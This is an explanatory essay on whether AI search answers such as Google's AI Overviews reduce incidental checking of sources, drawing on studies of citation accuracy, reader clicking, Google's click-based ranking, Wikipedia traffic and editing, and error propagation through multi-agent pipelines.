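An accuracy test compares answers with known facts, regardless of whether the cited pages support them. The New York Times asked the AI company Oumi to test Google's AI Overviews, and Oumi ran 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions and answers published by OpenAI. AI Overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3.

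Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. The second objection matters for the article's estimate that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The estimate applies an error rate from difficult questions to all of Google's searches, many of which are easier or produce no overview.

Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports results for the 1,609 overviews from the February test that Oumi could assess. About 91% answered the question correctly, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their citations. Most of the remaining 61% answered correctly but included at least one claim that the cited text did not support.

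In Oumi's test, the cited text supported 67% of individual claims, compared with 89% in the audit by Xu and colleagues. The two tests used different questions, but another likely reason for the gap is that Oumi compared claims only with the short passages that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues used whole pages. A reader who follows a link and reads only the highlighted passage is making a check closer to Oumi's. The overviews in Oumi's test were also much shorter, with about three claims each, so they averaged about one unsupported claim, not far from the 1.4 in the larger audit.

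Oumi also compared the two Gemini versions on 158 questions for which it had usable overviews from both. Wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, but the share of overviews with a correct answer and at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. These figures are rough because the sample is small, and Oumi judged the claims with its own claim-checking model. If the pattern holds, readers who open the links will find fewer mistakes and more claims they cannot confirm.

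Earlier tests of other AI search tools found weaker support. Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 audit in which about 30% of claims from even a top system were unsupported. These studies differ too much in their questions and methods to give a single error rate, but all suggest that readers who checked would often find problems.

### The objection that most visits checked nothing

Readers may never have done much checking. Most people did not open the sources behind what they read, and those who did usually wanted information rather than to check a claim. Even people who set out to check a claim often did it badly and became more confident in something false. If that is right, AI answers that are correct nine times out of ten could leave many readers better off than the pages they would otherwise have opened.

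There is some evidence that AI Overviews select better sources than a reader would find by clicking at random. Xu and colleagues found that half of the links on the ordinary first page of results led to platforms such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, compared with 14% of the links in overviews. Sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73 on a credibility scale from 0 to 1, while those in ordinary results averaged 0.61.

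But people don't click at random, and the top ordinary result, which loses the most clicks when an overview appears, was slightly more credible than the average source in the overview. Aral and colleagues, using another credibility database and a different set of searches, found that AI search cited fewer high-credibility sources than ordinary search. So it isn't clear that an overview leads people to better sources than they would have chosen.

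The objection is easier to judge if we distinguish between opening a source, noticing an error in it, and changing one's mind. A person can open a page without noticing anything wrong, or notice an error and still believe the claim. Someone can also stop believing a claim for a bad reason, without having found an error.

### Opening a source

Wikipedia articles link to their sources, so readers' clicks on those links provide a baseline from before AI answers. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) recorded these clicks on the English edition over four weeks in March and April 2019, excluding editors and automated visitors. Readers clicked a cited source on 0.29% of page views. The rate was 0.56% on computers and 0.13% on phones. The articles cited 24 million different web addresses, and 93% of them received no clicks during the month.

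Readers followed links more often from articles that were short or of low quality. Piccardi and colleagues take this to mean that people mostly wanted information that Wikipedia lacked. If they had mainly been checking its statements, long articles with many sources would have given them more to check. This supports the objection, although a person looking for extra detail can still notice a mistake by chance.

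On computers, the most common action was to hold the mouse over a footnote, which let readers see the source's title and often its date without opening it. Wikipedia gets so many page views that even one click per 300 adds up to millions of clicks a month. At that rate, somebody may find a bad citation in a popular article, but a rarely read article may go months without anyone opening its sources.

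Readers seem to click the links in AI Overviews at least as often as Wikipedia's footnotes. Chapekis and colleagues found clicks on cited sources in about 1% of visits to pages with an overview. This rate and Wikipedia's come from different years and kinds of page, but they don't suggest that readers regularly followed citations before AI answers arrived. However, someone who reads only the overview may not have opened any source page, whereas a Wikipedia reader who ignores the footnotes has still opened a page with its own warnings, edit history and discussion.

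People also often shared news without reading it. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analyzed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links from 2017 to 2020. In about 75% of the shares, the person had not clicked the link first. According to Penn State, the researchers thought people were reading only headlines and short descriptions. Many of the people best placed to warn others about a bad article had apparently never opened it. The study covered only Facebook, though, and some people may have read the article elsewhere before sharing it.

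People don't check much more when someone asks them to judge an AI answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They did not mention the references, so that students could decide for themselves whether to use them. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a click rate of about 12% and a hover rate of about 22%. The exact percentages don't mean much, because the sample was small and the systems date from July 2025, but clicking was rare even though the task was to judge accuracy.

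*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found a similar rate in a larger experiment. In it, 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer. They checked the citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. Checking meant holding the mouse over a citation number until the web address appeared, which might reveal an irrelevant website but not whether the page supported the answer.

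*AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) reports that in a multinational company's internal search tool for personnel matters, searches that displayed an AI answer had a higher click-through rate than those without one. The tool may have produced answers mainly when it had also found useful pages, which would raise the rate whether or not the answers encouraged clicking. Employees looking up their parental leave may also want to see the official policy, however good the summary is.

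Opening a source is the only one of the three steps for which there is good evidence of a change. That evidence comes from browser experiments by Agarwal and Sen and by Stephanie Wang and colleagues. The experiments also count against the objection, because people who saw no AI answer often opened search results, even if readers may have ignored footnotes.

### Noticing an error

Much of the research on noticing errors concerns lateral reading, or leaving a page to see what other sources say about it or its publisher. Professional fact-checkers do this early, often before reading much of the page. Students tend to stay on the page and judge it by its appearance, its web address or whether it lists references.

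Brodsky and colleagues tested 230 students at an American university before some of them took lessons in lateral reading. Each student judged four online items, such as a photograph, a news story or a medical article, and explained the judgment. Only 7.0% read laterally and reached the right conclusion on at least one item, and the share for any single item was between about 1% and 3%. The students correctly answered about three-quarters of the questions on a media knowledge test, so they knew, at least in general terms, what they were supposed to do.

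Adults in general do little better. Brodsky and colleagues cite research in which adults given the chance to verify information rarely searched for it, and when they did, they usually stayed on Google's results page. *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* notes that lateral reading can also be hard for Swedish students, especially those who think they are good at judging sources.

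Students who had taken the lessons read laterally and judged correctly on about one item in four, while the comparison group almost never did. On the item about fake news, the rates were 44% and 1%. The test took place only a few weeks after the lessons, so it doesn't show how long the habit lasted.

These figures suggest that deliberate verification is rare even when people are prompted, since the students had been asked how far they trusted each item. They are weaker evidence about incidental verification, because the scoring required a search elsewhere. A student who distrusted a page because of a suspicious date would have received a low score. The researchers also relied on written explanations, so they could have missed students who searched but didn't mention it. More than 1% to 3% of visitors may therefore notice a plain error on the page, at least when spotting it doesn't require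 outside knowledge.

Familiarity with the subject probably matters more than general checking skill. A nurse may recognize an impossible dose without looking anything up, and a shop owner may remember that an import duty changed last month. Tests built around viral photographs and political stories don't measure this kind of knowledge, so they may underestimate what people notice in their own work, where losing a visit to the source page could matter more.

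Aral and colleagues summarize two randomized experiments that offer the closest comparison between AI and ordinary search. People using AI search tools finished their tasks in about half the time, and when the AI was right, they were about as accurate as people using ordinary search. When it was wrong, they relied on it too much. This suggests that some of them would have avoided the error with ordinary search. But the experiments assigned people particular tasks, so they don't show how often someone with an everyday question happens to notice a mistake.

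Nobody appears to have measured how often people notice errors in their everyday use of source pages while looking for something else, either before AI answers were available or since. A study could ask people to find something on pages with known errors, show an AI answer to only half of them, and then ask everyone what they had noticed.

### Changing one's mind

Looking at more sources can also make people believe false claims. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which people judged recent news articles. The researchers used professional fact-checkers' ratings of the same articles to decide which ones were false or misleading.

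In the first experiment, encouraging people to search online raised the share who rated a false article as true by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 19%. In the second, each participant rated an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly rated an article false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated one true changed their answer to false or misleading.

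The researchers thought searching might work better once fact-checkers had time to respond, so they repeated the second experiment three to six months after the articles came out. The effect was about the same. It also appeared with false articles about COVID-19, a subject reliable news outlets had covered widely.

The fifth experiment recorded people's search results, and the increase in belief was mainly among those whose results included low-quality sources. False stories often use distinctive phrases, and searching for one can lead to other unreliable sites that repeat the story. A reader who opens three of these sites may think that three sources have confirmed it.

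A smaller study, *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, found the opposite. 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched for information about them. They rated the videos less credible after searching, although their initial ratings were already fairly low. Whether searching helps or does harm seems to depend on how easy it is to find good information.

These results suggest that some of the lost visits would have made people more confident in a falsehood instead of protecting them from it. But Aslett and colleagues chose popular stories and asked people to judge them soon after publication, when there was often little reliable coverage. The results apply less well to someone looking up a tax rate or a museum's opening date, for which an official page usually exists.

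Links in an AI answer can change what people believe, even if nobody opens them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed search results on nine public issues to 4,927 American adults. Adding reference links to AI answers raised trust by about the same amount whether the links were valid or made up. The effect was clear on only three of the nine topics, including inflation and jobs lost to AI.

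The links also led people to click more and spend longer on the results, so they did encourage some checking. When people saw identical text presented as either an AI answer or an ordinary search result, they trusted the AI version less on average. This comparison measures how a label affects trust, not whether people are more or less likely to change their minds after finding an error.

In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, some answers came with links chosen at random from other people's questions. People trusted these answers less than answers with relevant links, but more than answers with no links. Random links may be easier to spot than invented ones, since a link about mortgages looks odd next to an answer about the distance to the Moon. The invented references in Li and Aral's experiment may have looked more plausible.

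When people in the Ding experiment checked a random citation, they rated their trust in the answer at 7.6 out of 10, about the same as for an answer with no citation (7.7). People who were already doubtful may have been more likely to check, so checking may not have lowered their trust. But if it did, a glance at a web address was enough to remove the extra confidence an irrelevant link had created. People checked only about one answer in ten, so irrelevant links could still make the rest look more reliable.

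Aslett and colleagues measured whether people believed news stories, while Li and Aral, and Ding and colleagues, both used rating scales to measure trust in AI answers. Because these are different measures, the difference between their results would not show how AI answers have changed people's willingness to correct a false belief. A study of that change would need to give people the same false claim and the same evidence against it, with and without an AI answer, and ask what they believed before and after.

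## What visits tell search engines and publishers

Few readers who notice an error report it, but their visits can still help other people. When someone opens an outdated page and goes straight back to the search results, the search engine can record that. Search engines collect billions of these records and use them to reorder their results, so a bad page can drop in the rankings without anyone complaining about it. Visits also help publishers, because some readers fix mistakes or point them out, and traffic helps to pay the staff who check articles before publication.

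### How Google turns clicks into rankings

Most of what outsiders know about this process comes from the antitrust case the US government brought against Google in 2020. In one internal presentation, Google described its list of ten blue links as an unspoken question, "Which result is best?" People get some background from the titles and previews, and answer by clicking.

When someone searches for "bicycle import duty", Google logs the query, the user's location and device type, the results on the page and the result the user chose, according to a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025). It also logs whether and how quickly the user comes back. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Hyung-Jin Kim described the click signal as, historically, the time a user stayed on a page before returning to the results.

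Google's Navboost system is essentially a large table that counts how often people click each page for each query, with separate counts for different places and devices. It covers the most recent 13 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). Google combines these counts with many other signals into a score that sets the order of the results.

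The numbers below and the ten-second cutoff are invented because Google's formula is not public. An old news article that gives the duty as 6% ranks first, and a customs notice with the current 14% rate ranks second.

| Page | Clicks | Back within ten seconds | Stayed longer | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old article (6%) | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| Customs notice (14%) | 400 | 80 | 320 | 80% |

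Ranking by clicks alone would keep the old article on top, partly because people tend to click the first result. Nayak described an early Google signal with this flaw, which an engineer later corrected for. Ranking by the share of visitors who stayed would put the customs notice ahead, so later searchers would see 14% first, even though none of the 600 people who turned back told anyone why.

Some of the 600 saw the old date, while others may have disliked the ads. The method works whatever their reasons, as long as people leave misleading pages faster than good ones. A witness from Microsoft, which runs Bing, made a similar point in trial testimony quoted in the plaintiffs' filing *Google's Contracts Harm Competition In The General Search Services Market*. The witness said that when people click several results and go straight back each time, a search engine can use that behavior to identify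 which results are good.

Click records can also keep a page ranked highly just after it becomes wrong. On the day the government raises the duty, Navboost holds 13 months of visits by people who opened the old article, found the rate that was then correct and stayed. The engineer Eric Lehman told colleagues in Google's *Q4 Search All Hands* (2016) slides, "We do not understand documents. We fake it," meaning that Google judged pages mainly by how people reacted to them. Lehman said the method might fail for new, recently changed and rarely shown pages.

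Google does have a faster system for recent changes. Goodwin reports in *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak* that it uses only the last 24 hours of searches, with a delay of about ten minutes. But it can pick up a changed duty rate quickly only if enough people search for it that day.

### When an AI answer takes the click

If an AI Overview answers the question about bicycles, fewer people open either page and Google records fewer reactions. How much this matters depends on how many reactions Google recorded before. Suppose clicks fall by 40%, roughly the drop that Agarwal and Sen measured on searches with an overview. We can measure the effect on the old article's 40% figure by its standard error, which is how far chance alone typically moves a figure.

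| Clicks on the page before | Standard error before | Standard error after a 40% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 20 points |

Google can judge the popular page almost as well from 600 clicks, but its signal for the rarely visited page, which was already poor, gets worse. To collect as many clicks as before, Google would need about 22 months of records instead of 13. This would be possible, since it kept 18 months until 2017, but older clicks are a worse guide to pages that have since gone out of date.

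Google also has far more click data than its competitors. The court noted that Navboost's 13 months of data equal more than 17 years of Bing's. If overviews remove about 16% of all visits, as estimated earlier, Google would still have the equivalent of more than 14 years of Bing's data. A smaller search engine that lost the same share would have much less data left.

The people who still click may differ from those who stopped. In Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, Google's Liz Reid repeats the claim that overviews mainly remove bounce clicks. If so, the remaining clicks might be easier to interpret. A quick return to the search results is ambiguous, since a person who finds the right rate in five seconds leaves as fast as one who sees that the page is out of date. Without the quick-fact visitors, a larger share of quick returns would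 come from dissatisfied people.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives this idea little support, since quick returns were about as common with overviews as without. The sample of clicks probably changed more in subject matter, because nearly all the lost clicks came from people looking for facts. Google would therefore lose the most information about the pages where a wrong date or number matters.

People who click below an overview have also already read an answer. In 2018, Google's search staff argued that better previews lead to more informed clicks, which improve the data used for ranking (*Search Quality All Hands 2018*, 2023). By the same logic, a correct overview might make each remaining click more useful, while a wrong one could make it less useful. Someone who has just read that the duty is 6% may quickly leave the correct customs notice, thinking it is about something else.

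A search engine can learn from users' reactions to its answers, but these are harder to use. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NExT-Search*, point out that an AI search system works in several stages, but the user usually gives at most a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end. A thumbs-down on "the duty is 6%" doesn't show whether the system found an old page or misread a current one. With ordinary results, a quick return to the list at least shows which page the user rejected.

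Dai and colleagues propose letting users inspect and correct each stage. For people who don't want to, a personal AI agent would predict their preferences and supply the feedback. Only the first option brings back a person who might notice something unexpected. An agent that predicts preferences has no independent way to detect that the duty has changed.

*Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) suggests follow-up questions and changes of topic as possible signals, but notes that users of AI search often stop. This silence is even less informative than a thumbs-down, because someone who believes a wrong answer stops in the same way as someone who got a right one.

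*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) notes that when a language model searches on a person's behalf, it may write queries that people would not. A search engine then has to serve both people and models, but it gets human reactions only to the results it shows people.

### Whether the lost clicks made search more accurate

Clicks measure whether people liked a result, and people can like false pages. In *Unified Click Prediction*, slides from January 2016 that the trial made public, Google engineer Lehman (2023) warned that simply showing people what they want to click would promote clickbait and push down official pages. Lehman still considered clicks close enough to the real goal to be useful, provided that Google corrected the results for quality and relevance.

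According to the notes of the call with Nayak, Google's top result for a query asking whether the Holocaust occurred was a page by a Holocaust denier, and Google changed its system to put reliable pages first. The notes don't attribute that result to clicks, but they do record that Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are easy to manipulate and a poor guide to what helps users. Another internal presentation, Google's *Ranking for Research*, calls the link between user behavior and the quality of results "tenuous". Google needs a lot of traffic before it can draw conclusions.

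Search engines also have other evidence. Google scores the trustworthiness of pages separately, which it began doing about 17 years ago in response to content farms, sites that paid students 50 cents an article. About 16,000 human raters judge results for sample queries, according to Goodwin. A slide in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's 3 Pillars Of Search Ranking Via DOJ Documents* shows that Google also counts other behavior as feedback, including typing a new query. Google may also use records of visits made through its Chrome browser. The court found two exhibits suggesting this but heard no testimony about them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025).

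Raters and clicks have different weaknesses, though. Google's documents from 2018 and 2021, as Goodwin summarizes them, describe raters who misunderstood technical queries and undervalued fresh results. People who look up a duty rate because they are about to import bicycles are more likely to know that it changed last month. Searchers also far outnumber raters. Lehman compared about a million human ratings with 100 billion clicks, using the example of veterinarians' pages with "dvm" in the title. The clicks suggested that these pages ranked too low for searches beginning with "dr". There were only a couple of relevant cases in the human ratings, but about a million in the click data.

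That comparison is from 2016, and Google now needs less click data. It trains RankEmbed, a model that matches queries with pages by meaning, on search logs and human ratings. According to testimony in the court's ruling, RankEmbed is trained on a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models used and produces better results. Nayak testified that a later version particularly helped with rare queries, but according to the notes of the 2025 call, RankEmbed can perform poorly on them. A 40% cut in clicks also does the most damage for these queries.

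Fewer clicks could lead to worse search rankings and then to worse AI answers, which people would be less likely to check. The answers could get worse because they depend on the pages that a search engine retrieves. According to the same notes, the Gemini app can base its responses on results from FastSearch, a Google product that the notes cite as a demonstration of RankEmbed's quality.

Nobody appears to have shown that this happens. The court found no evidence that Google's larger store of click data made its AI answers better than its competitors', and noted that the Gemini app had no distinct advantage in factuality. *NExT-Search* argues that it happens but doesn't measure it, and *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* predicts it. The drop in clicks caused by overviews is well measured, and the trial established that Google ranks pages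 partly by clicks, but the step from fewer clicks to worse rankings is an inference.

Google could test it by training one version of its ranking system on all its clicks and another on a sample thinned to match the losses, then asking human raters to compare the results. Its live experiments would be a poor substitute because they count long clicks, which can fall when an overview satisfies people even if the ranking below it hasn't changed. Reid has said that Google still considers whether a page gets fewer bounce clicks when it judges shallow AI-written content, according to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid*, so the company evidently thinks its remaining clicks are worth using.

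### From reader to corrector

Clicks can move a bad page down the search results, but somebody still has to fix it. Wikipedia articles have an edit button, which AI answers lack, so a reader who notices a mistake can often fix it at once. For example, a reader who looks up the year a museum opened and finds two different years in the article can correct it, or raise the problem on the article's talk page for somebody else to settle.

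Other sites offer less direct ways to correct errors. A reader can leave a comment that later visitors will see, or write to an editor, who decides whether to print a correction. On a programming forum, someone who tries code and finds it no longer works can post a newer version. The evidence for each step differs by site.

| Step | Wikipedia | Programming forums | News sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people come | Measured | Measured as fewer questions | Measured |
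| Fewer of them notice errors | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |
| Fewer report or fix them | Editing measured, cause disputed | Inferred | Inferred |
| Errors last longer | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |

### Visits to Wikipedia

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports the 5% fall in Wikipedia's search traffic mentioned earlier. Google made AI overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but not in the European Union until early 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while readers of the German and French editions are mostly in Europe. The researchers therefore compared search visits to the same articles in different languages from December 2023 to December 2024.

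The comparison with German covers 499,927 articles, and its averages show how the method works.

| Edition | Monthly search visits per article before May 2024 | From May 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | −15.7% |
| German | 624 | 557 | −10.8% |

Both editions lost visits, so overviews can't explain the whole fall in English. If visits to the English articles had fallen only as much as visits to the German ones, the English articles would have averaged about 3,764 visits. The actual average is 5.45% lower, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan attribute this gap to overviews. The same comparison with French, using 530,873 articles, gives a gap of 4.82%. Together the estimates imply about 100 million fewer search visits a month.

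Because many English readers live outside the United States, the effect on Americans was probably larger. If Americans accounted for the entire loss, their search visits fell by about 13%. That estimate is likely too high, since Google introduced AI overviews in other countries during the same months. The data also combine Google with other search engines, and most searches in 2024 produced no overview.

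The estimate depends on the assumption that English and German traffic would have moved in parallel without overviews, but the two editions diverged a little in the months before May 2024. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan calculated that their result holds if later divergences were no more than 40% as large as the biggest earlier one, or 35% for French. The result therefore tolerates only limited divergence from other causes, such as news events that interested one country more than another. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period also found a fall, but its size, 16.5%, shows how much the estimate depends on the language chosen. The researchers give this comparison less weight because the Japanese audience is so different.

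The sample also leaves out obscure articles. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, hides monthly counts below ten, so the researchers kept only articles that reached ten search visits in both languages in every month before May 2024. On a page with fewer readers, one lost visitor may be the only person that month who could have noticed a mistake.

The Wikimedia Foundation's own figures cover all languages and every way of reaching the site. According to Pew Research Center, the Foundation reported in October 2025 that page views by people were down roughly 8% from the same months of the previous year. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* explains that bots imitating people caused a spike in traffic from Brazil in May, and that human visits looked steady until the Foundation improved its bot detection.

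The Foundation blamed social media as well as generative AI, so the 8% doesn't measure the effect of AI answers. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, cites an outside estimate of a 23% fall in visits between 2022 and 2025. The article's author doubts that AI summaries are the main reason.

### The number of people who edit

Wikipedia was losing editors long before AI answers existed. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) examined almost 25 years of the English edition in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System*. Monthly editing of articles has fallen by about 55% since it peaked around 2007, and the number of people editing articles each month has fallen by about 69%. The most active 1% now do a larger share of the work.

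More recent declines are also hard to blame on AI. New registrations have been falling since about 2021, and this is the main reason fewer new people become active editors, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Investigate the decline in user registrations*. ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of 2022. In a separate analysis, the Foundation found that the number of new active editors began to drop noticeably after May 2023 and fell faster from that October. Chatbots could have contributed to that drop, but AI Overviews came too late to have started it.

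Reeves and colleagues also looked for changes in editing after ChatGPT's release. Compared with article editing, activity on pages about Wikipedia's rules immediately fell by more than a fifth, while editing on article talk pages rose by about 11%. They found almost no sign of a change in longer-term trends. Readers might report mistakes on talk pages, so the results there are mildly reassuring. But because the study used article editing as its baseline, it can't show whether ChatGPT reduced that editing.

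It also excluded people who edit without an account. That is a serious gap for studying incidental verification, because a passing reader who corrects one date has little reason to register. Comparing those edits with the search visits to each article could show whether corrections fall when visits do.

Other research has found little effect on editing. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the evidence as muted, and Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite one study with weak signs of a decline in editing on articles that resemble ChatGPT's output. Even if corrections fell in proportion to visits, a loss of 5% to 8% would be small compared with the long decline in editors. But the loss could grow if having fewer readers also discourages the people who do most of the upkeep. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan point to earlier research suggesting that volunteers contribute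 more when they have a larger audience.

### Programming forums and newspapers

The clearest change is on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* summarizes several studies that found a sharp fall in questions after ChatGPT's release. These studies compare the site with other communities or periods to separate ChatGPT's effect from other trends, so they are stronger evidence than a before-and-after count.

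Some of the missing questions probably had answers on the site already, so little was lost when nobody asked them again. But corrections can also be lost when programmers ask a chatbot instead. If the chatbot's code fails, the programmer reports the error in a private conversation and may get a working version within a minute, but the next person with the same problem learns nothing from it. On the forum, that person might have found a comment explaining that the old answer stopped working after a software update. It is unknown how many such comments were never written, and people haven't stopped writing everywhere, since Reddit gained comments after overviews appeared.

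The process is harder to follow at newspapers. Wikipedia keeps a public history of every edit, but newspapers seldom say in a printed correction whether a reader, a source or a colleague noticed the mistake, so outsiders can't easily tell whether letters and emails about errors have fallen along with visits. The two need not move together, since the old United Airlines story attracted readers all Sunday and still stayed online.

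Many complaints probably come from people an article describes, who know the facts and have a reason to write. They may still find the article if an AI answer cites it. Publishers seem more likely to lose complaints from casual readers who know the subject. Someone who reads a wrong claim about a local school in an AI answer may not know which newspaper it came from, and may complain to the AI company or to nobody.

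### Paying for checks

Lost visits can also weaken deliberate verification, because many publishers pay for it with advertising revenue. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a site with ordinary display ads earns between $8.99 and $30.81 per thousand page views. If a fact-checker costs $70,000 a year (an invented but plausible figure), a publisher needs between 2.3 million and 7.8 million page views a year to cover the cost. Wikipedia carries no advertising, so this effect doesn't apply to it directly.

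UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after losing search traffic, and that Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026, citing the collapse of search traffic. However, Business Insider's traffic began falling before AI Overviews existed.

Neither case shows that anyone checked fewer facts. A company that cuts a fifth of its staff might dismiss salespeople or close a whole section, and check the remaining articles as much as before. It might also keep publishing at the same rate with fewer editors. The fall in traffic is measured and the staff cuts are reported, but any effect on checking or increase in errors is an inference.

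Small websites may be more exposed. UCLA Anderson Review describes research on people who started using chatbots in 2023. Their traffic to the 500 largest websites didn't fall significantly, but their traffic to the smallest ones, which together accounted for a quarter of all traffic, fell by 41.8%. The Planet D, a travel blog, lost half its traffic in 2024, soon after Google launched overviews. The owner of a small site is often its writer and only fact-checker. If the owner of a travel blog stops updating it but leaves it online, its ferry times and hotel prices will gradually go out of date, and AI systems can go on reading them.

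## How errors travel from one AI agent to the next

An out-of-date ferry timetable does more harm once one agent has copied a departure time into an itinerary and a second agent has booked a hotel to match. The second agent works from the itinerary and may never fetch the timetable. Two experiments published in 2026 tracked errors through pipelines like this. In one, errors became harder to detect as they moved along, while in the other, later agents corrected or removed many of them.

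### From a wrong cost figure to an approved report

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 errors in financial figures and followed them through four agents. A researcher agent extracts figures from a company's official filings. An analyst calculates growth rates and ratios, a writer turns them into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks that the report is internally consistent. Only the researcher has the filings. Each later agent receives the previous agent's text, with no links to the source.

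The pipeline worked on 140 questions with known numerical answers. After the researcher agent finished, a program changed two or three of its figures per question. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Planting the errors let Singh and Pawar know exactly what to look for later.

They illustrate the process with Boeing's cost of goods sold, which was $63.1 billion but appears in the researcher's text as $71.2 billion.

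| Agent | What it produces | What someone would need to catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Costs were $71.2 billion | The figure in the filing |
| Analyst | Costs rose 8.3% in a year | The figures for both years, and the calculation |
| Writer | Boeing faced "significant cost headwinds" because of supply chain disruptions | The same, plus the company's own explanation of its costs |
| Reviewer | Approval of a "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning" | The same, plus a reason to doubt an approved report |

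A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before. If so, costs actually fell by about 4%, and the writer agent gave a cause for an increase that never happened. The wrong figure is only 12.8% too high, below the range for planted errors, so the example may be an illustration and not one of the 346.

### Detection at each stage

Singh and Pawar ran two detectors on every agent's output. One was a model judge, GPT-4o, told to act as a financial auditor but not given the source documents. The other was a simple program that compared the numbers with the right answers.

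| Output of | Model judge | Program with the answers | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

In the final output, 23.7% of the errors escaped both detectors. Detection fell most when the analyst agent turned raw figures into growth rates and ratios. The reviewer agent made little difference, probably because it mostly edited what it received. About 70% of the errors remained detectable by at least one detector at every stage.

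Without the filings, a judge can only check whether a number is plausible. When Singh and Pawar gave the researcher's output to four other models or model versions, detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 in between. All four did better on percentages than on dollar amounts, since adding ten points to a profit margin often looks absurd while adding 13% to Boeing's costs does not. A stronger model will catch more errors, but it has little basis for detecting a wrong number that is plausible. The experiment did not include errors smaller than about 5%, which are presumably even harder to detect. Singh and Pawar also report no false-alarm rate for the judge, so a high detection rate could partly reflect a tendency to flag correct figures too.

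Some of the fall in detection may be harmless, because a detector can't find an error that is no longer in the text. In a separate run with no checks, Singh and Pawar recorded whether each wrong figure was still in the text after each stage. The text still contained 96.8% of the errors after the researcher, 92.2% after the analyst, 65.9% after the writer and 60.7% at the end. So about 39% of the errors disappeared on their own, most of them when the writer condensed the analysis into a short report.

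The fall in the judge's detection rate from 72.0% to 50.9% mixes errors that became harder to recognize with errors that disappeared, and the data don't separate the two. If errors had disappeared at the same rate in the detection test as in the other run, the judge would have caught 74% of the remaining errors at the first stage and 84% at the last. That estimate can't be quite right, because the two detectors together caught 76.3% at the last stage, more than the 60.7% that would have remained. The runs used different models, GPT-4o mini for the detection test and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the other. A wrong cost figure can also drop out while the growth rate calculated from it stays.

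### Checks at the end and checks at every handoff

Singh and Pawar then tested where to put a check. They ran the Gemini pipeline on the same 140 questions without checks, with one check after the last agent, and with a gate at every handoff. A gate is a check that must run before the next agent receives the material.

| Result | No checks | Check at the end only | Gate at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
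| Planted errors left in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Planted errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one, but their comparison changes more than the timing. When a gate found a wrong figure, it passed a correction to the next agent. The end check could only flag errors, and no agent came after it to correct them. A check that cannot change the report cannot reduce its errors, so the end check's poor result of 58.4% largely follows from the design, and the small difference from having no check is probably chance.

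A fairer test would send the flagged report back for revision. That might have worked well, because the program with the answers found 67.1% of the planted errors in the final output of the detection test. Checking early would still avoid redoing the later work, a benefit this experiment can't measure.

The gates were also given correct reference values to compare with each number in an agent's output, and they rejected a correct figure only once in 266 interventions. A company's own gate would first have to find the right line of the right filing, a step where many mistakes happen. The 16.2% is therefore better read as a sign of what gates could do with perfect reference data than as a forecast for gates in practice.

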